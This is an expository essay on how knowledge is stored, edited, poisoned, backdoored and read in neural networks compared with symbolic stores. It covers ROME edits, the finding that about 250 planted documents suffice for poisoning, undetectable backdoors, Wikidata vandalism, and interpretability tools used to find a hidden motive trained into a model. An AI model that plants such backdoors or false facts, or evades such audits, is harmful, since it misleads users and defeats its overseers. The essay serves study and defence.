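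The apparent location of a fact in a model's layers barely helped to predict how well an edit would work. Many facts appeared to lie well outside the layers that editing methods normally change, and ROME changed them anyway. On a scale where 100% means that the new answer has become certain, edits averaged above 96% at every layer tested except the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding each fact's apparent location raised this to only 94.8%.

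One likely reason is that an edit can override a fact without removing it. A network passes information through many layers, and a change in one can outweigh what the others supply. This makes tampering easier, because an editor doesn't need to know where the original fact is. It also makes it harder for an owner to delete something, since a model that has stopped giving an answer may still hold the information.

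### Facts that follow from the edited one

In a knowledge base, truth maintenance revises the conclusions that depend on a changed statement. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, asked whether editing one fact in a network also updates related facts. If an editor changes the footballer Lionel Messi's club to Inter Miami, the model's answers about his league and country of residence should change too, but its answer about who his mother is should not.

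To be fair to the editing methods, the evaluation counted only successful edits and questions about facts the model had known beforehand. Average accuracy on the related questions was between 38% and 66%, depending on the model and method. ROME usually carried a change over to another name for the same person, but it was much worse at logical consequences. In GPT-J, it got 54% of these right for randomly chosen facts and 5.5% for facts about popular subjects, which have more connections to update.

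When ROME failed in the language model LLaMA, the model gave the old answer in about a fifth of cases, avoided answering in 45%, and produced something wrong or irrelevant in the rest. An owner who uses ROME to correct a fact may therefore damage related knowledge that was previously right.

Cohen and colleagues got better results by leaving the weights unchanged and putting the new fact in the prompt, starting with the word "Imagine", before the question. This beat ROME by 29 percentage points in LLaMA. *ChainEdit* (2025) uses explicit logical rules to work out what else an edit should change. In both cases an explicit statement or rule helps, which supports the argument for combining distributed and symbolic knowledge.

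### Stricter tests

Later evaluations have also found lower success rates than first reported. Early tests often gave the model the correct beginning of an answer and checked whether it could continue. In normal use a model has to produce the whole answer itself, and one wrong word can lead to others. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compares the two kinds of test on a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. ROME's success rate on false statements like the one about Pierre Curie fell from 99.6% to 83.6%. On QAEdit, a different set of questions, ROME's rate fell from 95.5% to 58.5%, and that of MEND, which uses a second network to calculate the change, fell from 94.2% to 33.3%.

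Models that write out their reasoning are harder to edit cleanly. *CRANE* (2026) examines models that reason about both text and images. When a fact is inserted, these models reason about how it contradicts their existing knowledge instead of simply accepting it. Editing methods that changed the weights deeply enough for the models to apply the new fact to other questions also destroyed the format of the models' reasoning. Gentler methods preserved the format, but the models didn't apply the new fact to other questions.

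The same weakness limits the effect of deliberate falsehoods. In *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026), edits planted false facts at high success rates, but the edited models were much worse at multi-step reasoning from those facts. If someone planted the claim that azithromycin is a penicillin, a model might repeat it and still recommend the drug to a patient who is allergic to penicillins.

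That inconsistency offers some protection, because a planted belief does less harm if the model can't use it. But the protection may not last, since the gap between repeating a false fact and reasoning from it was largest in the smaller models, and Cohen and colleagues found that larger models handled the consequences of edits better. A more capable model might spread a planted falsehood through everything it concludes, or it might notice that the falsehood conflicts with the rest of its knowledge, as the models in *CRANE* sometimes did. Most of the measurements come from models far weaker than those of late 2026, so it's unclear which is more likely.

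The flaws in editing also matter less to an attacker than to the model's owner. A hospital correcting its model needs every related answer to be right, but someone who wants to insert a wrong answer about one drug may not care what else the edit breaks.

### Changes made through training

Editing a model with ROME requires write access to its weights. Data poisoning requires only a way to plant material in the training data, so restricting access to the finished weights does not prevent it. Poisoning can change what a system does as well as which facts it repeats.

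Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a certain percentage of the training text, which would make larger models safer because they train on more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training models from scratch. The models had from 600 million to 13 billion parameters and trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, with larger models getting more tokens.

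About 250 planted documents were enough at every size. The largest training set was more than 40 times the smallest, so the planted share fell by a similar factor, but the planting was no less effective. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model.

The three-fact memory suggests a reason. Storing more facts in it doesn't change the answer for a key that overlaps with none of them. Similarly, if a planted pattern has little in common with ordinary text, more ordinary text will do little to weaken it. This is only an analogy, but it fits the result better than the idea that clean data dilutes the planted data.

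In the main experiments, the model learned to produce gibberish when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt. This behaviour is easy to measure, but it requires the model to learn only one new association. A false belief that a model applies consistently, or a hidden goal that it pursues in unfamiliar situations, would be much more complicated, and 250 documents might be far too few to instil either. The largest model tested was also small by the standards of 2026, so it is uncertain whether the number of documents needed stays constant for the leading models.

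Even with those limits, the result weakens the argument that a system is safe because each document contributes so little to it. Designers of a distributed system can't rely on its size for protection and have to control its training data.

### Leaving knowledge out

Controlling the training data can also make it harder to tamper with a model by restoring knowledge its developers wanted it to lack, such as how to make biological weapons. Developers can instead train the model on everything and then try to suppress the dangerous part. But Hase and colleagues' results suggest that changing an answer may leave the underlying information in place, and further training can then bring it back.

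*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tests the alternative of removing the material before training. The researchers filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on the rest. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on up to 300 million tokens of text on the subject. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after ordinary training. The filtering caused no noticeable loss of unrelated abilities.

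Three hundred million tokens can fail to restore a subject even though 250 documents can plant a behaviour, because the planted behaviour was a single association, while a field of biology consists of a great many facts and skills. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments showed that a network stores a fact reliably only after seeing it many times. Training must therefore teach nearly the whole field to a model that never learned it, but may only need to undo the suppression if the knowledge was suppressed.

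Filtering keeps dangerous knowledge out of the weights, but the filtered models could still use such information if somebody put it in the prompt, and a model with a search tool might find it without help. Enough further training would presumably teach them the subject as well.

Filtering also helps only with knowledge the owners can do without. A hospital can leave weapons research out of its model, but not the fact that amoxicillin is a penicillin. Anyone with write access to the weights can still try to change what the model has stored about amoxicillin.

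## Altering a store of statements, and noticing a change in either form

Anyone who can write to the hospital's drug list can add the false line "azithromycin is a penicillin". How far the damage spreads and whether anyone notices depend partly on whether the line contradicts something already in the store.

### How a contradiction spreads

Suppose the drug list already contains "azithromycin is not a penicillin" when somebody adds the opposite. In classical logic, the standard system of deduction, a store with both statements implies every other statement, true or false. It takes three steps to derive "Oslo is in Spain":

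1. Azithromycin is a penicillin. (This is in the store.)
2. Azithromycin is a penicillin, or Oslo is in Spain. (An "or" statement is true if either part is true.)
3. Oslo is in Spain. (The store also contains "azithromycin is not a penicillin", which leaves only the second part of step 2.)

Nothing in the argument depends on Oslo, so the same steps could prove that Ada has no allergies, or that she is allergic to water. A program can prove anything in this way only if its statements contradict each other. Critics of logical systems sometimes claim that a single false belief is enough, but a false statement that conflicts with nothing affects only the conclusions that depend on it.

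Many programs would never take these steps. The hospital's program, for example, works backwards from a question using stored rules, none of which attaches an arbitrary "or" to a fact. Programs that look for contradictions are more vulnerable to this problem. In the earlier example from Cyc, the program showed that a parent was smiling by assuming the opposite and deriving a contradiction. If the store already held two conflicting statements about azithromycin, a program that didn't check the source of the contradiction could use that conflict to reject the assumption and conclude that the parent was smiling. It could prove in the same way that the parent was not smiling. A program can avoid this by rejecting an assumption only when the contradiction depends on it.

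### Containing the damage

Cyc's contexts, which its staff call microtheories, offer some protection. The hospital could put its own drug list and the manufacturers' data sheets in separate contexts. The program then couldn't use a conflict between them to prove unrelated statements about Oslo, and it could report the conflict to a pharmacist. But specialised contexts usually inherit statements from general ones, so a false statement in the context for all medicines would reach every ward.

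Another defence is to change the logic. In 1977 the logician Nuel Belnap proposed a system for computers that receive information from several sources. It gives each statement one of four values, depending on whether the sources have reported it as true, false, both or neither. In the example, "azithromycin is a penicillin" has the value "both" and "Oslo is in Spain" has the value "false". Step 2 still holds, because one source supports its first part. Step 3 fails, because one source's denial of the first part no longer rules that part out.

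Logics of this kind, called paraconsistent, also block some useful reasoning. A doctor who knows that an infection is bacterial or viral, and learns that it is not bacterial, concludes that it is viral. This inference uses step 3, which Belnap's logic doesn't allow without further assurance that the sources agree on whether the infection is bacterial.

A program can also rank its sources and keep the statement from the more trusted one when two conflict. If the hospital trusts the national medicines regulator more than its own typists, the regulator's entry for azithromycin overrides the false line. But if someone put false statements in the regulator's list, the program would keep them and discard the true statements they conflicted with.

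### A false statement that contradicts nothing

Contexts, tolerant logics and rankings help only when statements conflict. If the drug list has no other entry for azithromycin, the false statement "azithromycin is a penicillin" contradicts nothing. Deletions are even harder to detect by logic. Removing "Ada is allergic to penicillins" creates no contradiction, but the program stops warning about amoxicillin.

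*Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2025) describes a case of tampering with Wikidata, a public knowledge base that anyone can edit and that search engines and digital assistants draw on. In 2017 a vandal changed its entry for Bulgaria, and iPhone users who asked for the country's national anthem got the answer "Despacito", a hit song at the time. A rule that an anthem must be a piece of music would not have blocked the edit, because "Despacito" is one.

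The more rules a store has, the more likely a false statement is to conflict with one. Wikidata has many constraints, and according to *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata* (2024), software can apply them while someone is editing or run them later as queries. Some concern classes that should share no members, like Cyc's rule about moose and mice. But *WiCleanData* (2026) counts about 6 million violations of Wikidata's rules on what type of thing a property can apply to, and many of the flagged statements are true, because the rules are incomplete. A planted falsehood that broke a rule would be hard to pick out among these violations.

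Catching a falsehood that is consistent with the other statements in the store requires comparing it with the world or with documents about the world. *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs* (2024) uses a language model to compare statements with documents. In one test case, the statement that Václav Havel received the Gottlieb Duttweiler Prize lacked a required reference, so the software searched the web for documents that might support it. Wikidata has roughly 1.5 billion statements to check, and each result depends on the quality of the documents the software finds.

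### Vandalism in Wikidata

Wikidata provides the best evidence on what happens to a large store of statements that strangers can alter. In *Vandalism Detection in Wikidata*, Heindorf, Potthast and colleagues (2016) examined 24 million manual edits made between October 2012 and October 2014. They counted an edit as vandalism if an editor had undone it with a tool reserved for undoing vandalism. By this measure, 103,205 edits, or 0.4%, were vandalism. In a sample they checked by hand, 86% of the edits counted as vandalism were in fact vandalism.

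They then trained a detector on 47 features of each edit. Its performance depended on which part of an entry the edit changed:

| | Labels and descriptions | Statements and links |
|---|---|---|
| Share of edits that were vandalism | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| ROC-AUC | 0.985 | 0.981 |
| Precision-recall AUC | 0.575 | 0.216 |

ROC-AUC is the probability that the detector gives a random act of vandalism a higher score than a random good edit. Precision-recall AUC is roughly the share of flagged edits that are vandalism, averaged over stricter and looser settings. The two measures can differ this much because vandalism is rare. About 200 of every 100,000 edits to statements are vandalism. A detector that caught 90% of these and flagged only 2% of the good edits would flag 180 acts of vandalism and 1,996 good edits, so only about 8% of the edits it flagged would be vandalism.

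The detector also relied much more on who had made an edit than on what the edit said. Vandalism made up 12.4% of unregistered users' edits and 0.07% of registered users' edits. In an early version of the detector, features of the user and the circumstances reached a precision-recall AUC of 0.289 on their own, while features of the statement itself reached 0.005, which is close to chance. Heindorf and colleagues also tried to flag values that would be unexpected for the kind of thing being described, but this didn't help.

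In *Building Automated Vandalism Detection Tools for Wikidata*, Sarabadani, Halfaker and Taraborelli (2017) reported that their tool, which Wikidata adopted, also relied heavily on the characteristics of the user. They reported that it caught 89% of vandalism while reducing the work of volunteer patrollers by 98%.

All these figures depend on vandalism that somebody noticed. In *Overview of the Wikidata Vandalism Detection Task at WSDM Cup 2017*, Heindorf, Potthast and colleagues (2017) extended the data to 82 million edits, of which editors had rolled back 198,147. The paper gives a rough estimate, based on a hand check of only 1,000 edits, that another 800,000 or so were vandalism but not labelled as such. Editors had corrected some of these by other means. The best of five new detectors in the contest reached a ROC-AUC of 0.947.

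Newer detectors rely more on the content of an edit. Trokhymovych and colleagues converted each change into a short text and gave it to a language model, so that one system could handle labels and statements in many languages. With their detector, patrollers would have to review 29% of edits to find 99% of the vandalism, compared with 55% with the existing tool. A version that used no information about the user did about as well as one that used only user information and other background data. Earlier systems had not achieved this. Vandalism in languages other than English still lasted more than twice as long as vandalism in English.

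So a readable store can survive a lot of careless tampering if enough people watch it. There is much less evidence about careful tampering. If an established account added a plausible false date and nobody undid the edit, it might never be counted in the statistics.

A few planted texts can also corrupt a store that a language model consults. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) reports that when one planted rule made up 1.6% of a small store, about 85% of prompts retrieved it. This figure measures how often the rule reached the model, not how often the model gave a wrong answer. A larger store may be harder to corrupt, although size did not help in the training experiments, where about 250 documents were enough for every model. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026)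 cites a replication in which planted passages worked less well as the store grew from tens of documents to more than a thousand.

### Proving that a file has changed

Wikidata keeps every version of an entry, along with the time of each edit and the editor's name or IP address. Anyone can compare two versions and restore the older one. The history is useful only if the person who altered the entry can't also alter the history.

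Owners can record a checksum for a file without a public history, but simply adding up the numbers in the file can miss a deliberate change. In the three-fact memory, the weights are (0.5, 1.5, −0.5, 0.5), which add up to 2. The edit that reversed the Oslo fact changed them to (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5), which also add up to 2.

A cryptographic hash can reveal a change to either a network's weights or a store of written statements. SHA-256, a common one, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, and changing a single weight or letter will almost certainly produce a different number. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

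The owner still has to keep the original hash somewhere safe, since anyone who replaces both the file and a hash stored next to it leaves no mismatch. A digital signature makes this easier. The owner signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Someone who alters the file can compute a new hash but can't sign it without the secret key.

A signature proves only that the file is the one the owner signed. If a pharmacist signs the drug list after somebody has added the false line, the signature is still valid. The same is true of a signed model whose training data contained planted documents. Provenance records are meant to cover the period before signing by listing the data, code and steps that went into a file, and who was responsible for each. They can help an owner find where a planted document came from, as long as the record keepers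 were honest.

Developers have begun to apply these methods to models. Hugging Face, a website that distributes models, lists a SHA-256 hash for each large file. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. A large model usually consists of many files, so the tool hashes each one and signs the list of hashes. Nvidia began signing models in its catalogue the same year.

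Signatures rely on hard mathematical problems, and some of these may be easier than people thought. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods that internet security depends on. These are flaws in the mathematics itself, so they were there before anyone noticed them. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of the American standards agency NIST, which use different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, and their critical systems sooner.

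The statement does not specify an algorithm, so it is unclear whether it applies to model signatures. If a signature scheme failed, an owner who still had a trusted copy of the model could sign that copy again with a newer scheme.

### Finding out what the change did

Once a hash reveals a change, an owner with a trusted copy can restore it, whichever form the knowledge takes. The owner may also want to know what the change did, for instance to warn patients who received wrong advice. With a store of statements, a program can compare the two files and show the new line, "azithromycin is a penicillin". If the store uses truth maintenance, it can also list the conclusions that depended on that line.

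For weights, the comparison produces a list of differences between numbers. In the three-fact memory, anyone who has the keys can take the dot product of this list with each key and see that only the Oslo answer changed. Nobody has a complete list of keys for a large language model, so the differences usually don't show which facts changed, though they may show which layer someone edited.

Legitimate updates make tampering harder to notice. A new version of the drug list might contain forty new lines, and a pharmacist can read them all. Ordinary further training can shift nearly every weight in a model, so a malicious change made at the same time would not stand out. A malicious change would also be hard to find in a store of statements if a machine rewrote a million of them overnight, although people could still read a sample.

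### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A file can't be compared with a clean copy if there never was one. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The model does well on all the bank's tests, but it contains a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the answer for any application by slightly altering a few details, such as the last digits of the loan amount. A signature from the company would show only that the company meant to deliver this model.

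They proved two main results about whether the bank could find out using an efficient test, meaning one whose running time doesn't grow too fast as the model gets bigger.

| What the bank can examine | Which models the result covers | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model's answers | Any classifier | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse |
| All the weights and training data | Certain networks with one hidden layer | Certain lattice problems, or a problem about hidden groups in random networks, are hard |

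If the bank sees only the model's answers, no efficient method can find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. This result relies on about as weak an assumption as any in cryptography, one that ordinary digital signatures also need. Seeing examples of altered applications wouldn't help an outsider create new ones.

The result about weights is more striking, because reading every number in the model would not help the bank. The bank could even confirm that the company had followed the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and still miss the change, because the company would only have to tamper with the random numbers that the procedure uses at the start.

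A lattice is a regular grid of points in a space with many dimensions, and the relevant problem is to find unusually short steps between its points. In November 2026, Anthropic published other work on lattices, which the joint statement describes as unrelated to the weaknesses it announced. The Cryptography Incident Review Group assessed that work in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Anthropic had found a theoretical quantum attack on lattices with a special structure, but no better attack on unstructured ones, which the theorem needs. The assumption therefore still looks sound. If it failed, this backdoor might become detectable.

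The result about weights applies only to networks with a fixed, random first layer, where training changes just the layer after it. Developers of language models train all the layers. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. The proofs also concern models that choose between two answers rather than models that write long texts. They show that backdoors of this kind can exist, but they don't show that anyone has planted one.

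An owner may also be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. The bank could supply the random numbers and demand a proof that the company used them, but this works only if the bank already knows which training procedure it wants. It could instead add random noise to each application and combine the model's answers, so that tiny changes no longer matter. That fails if the backdoor uses larger changes than the bank expected, and too much noise makes the model less accurate.

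The company in the example controls the training. Someone who can only plant examples in the training data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves this for a common type of poisoning, in which the secret rule for when the backdoor should respond reaches the model only through the labels on the planted examples. The model can learn the rule only if a defender with the same number of labelled examples could learn it too, and if the model can't learn it, the backdoor doesn't work.

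Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule was easy to learn, the poisoned models followed it on new inputs with 86–94% accuracy, and defenders recovered it with 85–93% accuracy. When the rule was hard, both accuracies stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. However, the defenders started with examples of inputs that did and did not set off the backdoor, which an owner who suspects nothing won't have.

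A model written as explicit rules could still contain a backdoor, since the result about answers covers any classifier. Explicit rules would help only if people inspected them. In a loan program with fifty readable rules, an extra rule that approved applications based on a pattern in their last digits would look suspicious. Among a billion machine-written rules with names like G1073, it could easily go unnoticed.

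## Reading knowledge held in weights, and whether readability costs robustness

A bank that reads every weight in a loan model sees only numbers. To judge whether some of them belong to a backdoor, it needs to know what the parts of the network represent. The obvious place to start is a single neuron, one of the network's units. Researchers collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for what those inputs have in common. Often the inputs fall into several unrelated groups. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls the best-known example, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

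### More features than neurons

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network uses overlapping directions to represent more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as being about medicine, and a layer has one dimension per activation. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks learn to represent features this way.

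Suppose a layer has only two neurons but must represent three topics. It can give each topic a direction, with the three directions evenly spaced around a circle:

- Medicine: (1, 0)
- Football: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Cooking: (−0.5, −0.87)

If a text covers several topics, the activations contain the sum of those topics' directions. The next layer detects which topics are present by taking the dot product of the activations with each direction and replacing negative results with zero.

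| Topics in the text | Activations | Medicine | Football | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Football | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Medicine and football | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Together, the two neurons identify any single topic exactly, because the interference between topics is negative and the cut-off at zero removes it. When two topics occur together, each appears at half strength, and when all three do, they cancel out. Neither neuron stands for a topic by itself; the first, for example, has an activation of −0.5 for both football and cooking.

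The arrangement therefore suits features that seldom occur together. Suppose each topic appears independently in one text in ten, and we measure error as the sum of the squared differences between the right answers and the network's. A network that gives medicine and football a neuron each and ignores cooking has an average error of 0.1, compared with about 0.017 for the three-way arrangement. If each topic appears in half of all texts, ignoring cooking is slightly better, with an average error of 0.5 compared with 0.56 for the three-way arrangement.

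Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in training. Their networks had to squeeze a list of features x into fewer numbers and then rebuild it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here W is a grid of weights, b is a list of adjustable offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimised Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. With five features and two dimensions, a network whose features were always present kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five in a pentagon. The analysis of three features in two dimensions covers an opposite pair with the third feature in its own dimension, but triangles were also among the shapes found.

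The number of directions that are almost at right angles can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a layer with thousands of neurons could hold far more features than neurons. However, Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how much of this carried over from toy networks to real ones.

Cammarata, who helped find some of the early evidence for superposition in image models, now thinks he and others misread it. The model in question, InceptionV1, had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with newer design features meant to help deep layers learn, without changing its size or training data, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader categories, such as all cars instead of particular kinds of car, but still didn't mix unrelated things.

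Cammarata also examined Qwen3-32B, a language model. In preliminary audits, about 90% of "neuron poles" (roughly, the positive and negative sides of a neuron, counted separately) had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He thinks many neurons that seem to mix jobs have one original job that spread to related cases. For instance, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself".

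Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and acknowledges that these figures depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on how broadly a "job" is defined. They still seriously challenge the idea that individual neurons are unreadable, and they fit Geva and colleagues' finding that students could spot at least one pattern for every key they examined in an older language model. But knowing each neuron's main job doesn't explain how thousands of neurons combine to produce an answer.

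### Pulling the features apart

If superposition is real, researchers need to recover the features before they can study them. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* proposed doing this with a sparse autoencoder, a separate small network trained on the activations of the one under study. It converts those activations into a longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from the list. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Interpretability*, use this version:

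z = TopK(A(h − b) + c)

ĥ = Dz + b

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Here h is the original list of activations, z is the longer list, and ĥ is the reconstruction. Training sets the grids A and D and the offsets b and c. TopK keeps the K largest numbers and sets the rest to zero, which forces the autoencoder to describe each input with a few features. The loss is the sum of the squared errors, averaged over many inputs. Other versions drop the limit K and add a penalty to the loss, λΣ|zᵢ|, which rises with the total activity in z.

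In the three-topic example, a well-trained autoencoder would have three entries in z, one for each direction. For a text about medicine, with activations (1, 0), the entries are 1, −0.5 and −0.5 before the cut. If K is 1, only the first is kept, and the reconstruction is exact. For a text about both medicine and football, the entries are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The autoencoder can keep only one of the two topics, and the squared error is 0.75. A larger K reduces such errors but gives people more entries to read.

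These formulas don't name the entries, so researchers have to work out what each one stands for from the texts that activate it. Wentworth wanted people to interpret symbolic models without labels too. There may be millions of entries, which is too many for people to label by hand, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes software that has language models write the labels. The owner must then trust another opaque model to label the first one's entries correctly.

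Even when features are labelled well, there can be too many to read. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or word choice. Anthropic's researchers tried averaging the model's activations over a whole conversation turn before looking for features. In one test, a model had wrongly said that 95 was the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary autoencoder's strongest features concerned digits and arithmetic, but the averaged version's strongest feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

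However, averaging loses detail. When a language model had to use a turn's features to pick it out of ten, it succeeded 95% of the time with the ordinary version and 74% with the averaged one. But when asked which features described a turn more completely, it chose the averaged version's 77% of the time. Both versions can also miss features altogether, and a low reconstruction error doesn't show which ones.

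### Following features through a calculation

A list of features shows what a network represents at one moment, but not how it gets from a question to an answer. Circuit tracing is an attempt to recover those intermediate steps. A circuit is a set of features or neurons, together with their connections, that produces a particular behaviour.

Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic developed a widely used version in 2025. They trained a substitute for the network's feed-forward layers that produces nearly the same output using sparse features. They ran one prompt through it and calculated how much each active feature contributed to later ones. If a feature has an activation of 2 and its connection to a later feature has a strength of 0.4, it contributes 0.8. Discarding the small contributions leaves a diagram connecting the words of the prompt to the answer.

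Jack Lindsey and colleagues studied how the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". They found that the model represented possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", at the end of that line, before it had written any of the next. Nobody could have learned this from the finished poem, because a model that chose its rhyme at the last moment might have written the same words.

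*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes the limits of such diagrams. Ameisen's method doesn't fully explain why an attention layer attends to one word instead of another. The general connections between features are also noisy, so researchers must calculate a new diagram for every prompt. A diagram of one loan application would show how the model handled that application, but not whether another application would trigger a backdoor. An earlier method by Samuel Marks and colleagues produced circuits with thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of connections. Gao and colleagues also point out that a circuit built from substitute features may partly reflect the substitute instead of the network.

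### Turning activations into sentences

Sparse features need expert interpretation, so researchers have tried to translate activations directly into ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do this with two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives a list of activations and writes a description. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. Training rewards the pair for a close match:

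loss = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

V(h) is the description, and the reconstructor R turns it back into activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if R does no better than always predicting the average activations and 1 if its reconstruction is perfect. Their versions reached 0.6–0.8.

They applied the method to the rhyme in a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. The description of the model's activations at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. They rewrote it to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's original activations. The model often ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" instead. This is good evidence that the description captured something the model uses, although the change worked only about half the time.

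The descriptions have also helped solve practical problems. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker, which led researchers to faulty training data in which only the questions had been translated into English. In a separate test, auditors had to find the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors who used the descriptions without seeing the training data succeeded only 12–15% of the time, but those with other tools succeeded less than 3% of the time.

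The tool's descriptions also include fabricated details. One description of the carrot poem quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Anyone can catch an error like this by reading the text, but a false statement about what the model was planning may look just as convincing, and there is nothing to check it against. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods.

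An outside test suggests that training does little to keep the descriptions true. The training described above starts from summaries written by Claude. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, in which researchers replaced these summaries with deliberately false ones.

| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
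| Plausible statements before the final training stage | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible statements after it | 7.6% | 0.7% |

A statement is "plausible" here if another language model judged it true of the text. The version trained on falsehoods rebuilt the activations almost as well as the normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. In the normal version, the final stage made the statements less accurate. One likely reason is that the last part of each description, which usually quotes the latest word correctly, carries most of the information. A version trained on that part alone reached 0.67.

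The test used a small model and a fifth of the documents that Anthropic had used for the same model. Anthropic's version for Opus 4.6 did better: 64% of its statements about themes were plausible, as were 28% of those about particular people or things and 24% of those about details. Yet it explained less of the variance (0.61), so a good reconstruction score is poor evidence that a description is true. The method also takes a lot of computation, since it writes hundreds of tokens for every list of activations it translates.

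### From complete explanations to nearer uses

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team was now concentrating on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. For years the team's main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact, but this proved difficult.

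One reason is that developers have relied on reading what models write while they reason, and this is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Anthropic also needs to investigate past misbehaviour, including models' attacks on real computer systems, and this often depends on knowing what was happening inside the model when it acted. Some of the monitors Anthropic runs on its deployed models now rely on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

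Google DeepMind's team had made a similar choice a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues published in December 2025, describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on them. Two leading teams have thus prioritised partial answers. A monitor can be useful if it catches some bad behaviour, but guaranteeing that a network contains no altered fact would require a much more complete account of the network.

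### What readability costs in ability

All of these methods are meant to read a network after training. Training a network to be more readable from the start makes it easier to measure the drawbacks of readability. The network might become less capable, less tolerant of noise and hostile inputs, or easier to edit. People often treat evidence about one drawback as evidence about the others.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much capability a model loses when it is made easier to read. They trained transformers on Python code and forced nearly all the weights to be zero by keeping only the largest in each matrix after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand survived. Each neuron then had only a few connections, which made it harder for the network to spread a concept over many neurons.

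They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task, they froze parts of the model at their average activation and searched for the smallest circuit that could still reach an average loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. When sparse and dense models performed equally well on ordinary code, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in the dense models, where nearly all weights are non-zero.

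One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and people can read it almost like a short program. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention layer then uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. Freezing everything outside such circuits left performance on the tasks intact, while removing the circuits severely damaged it.

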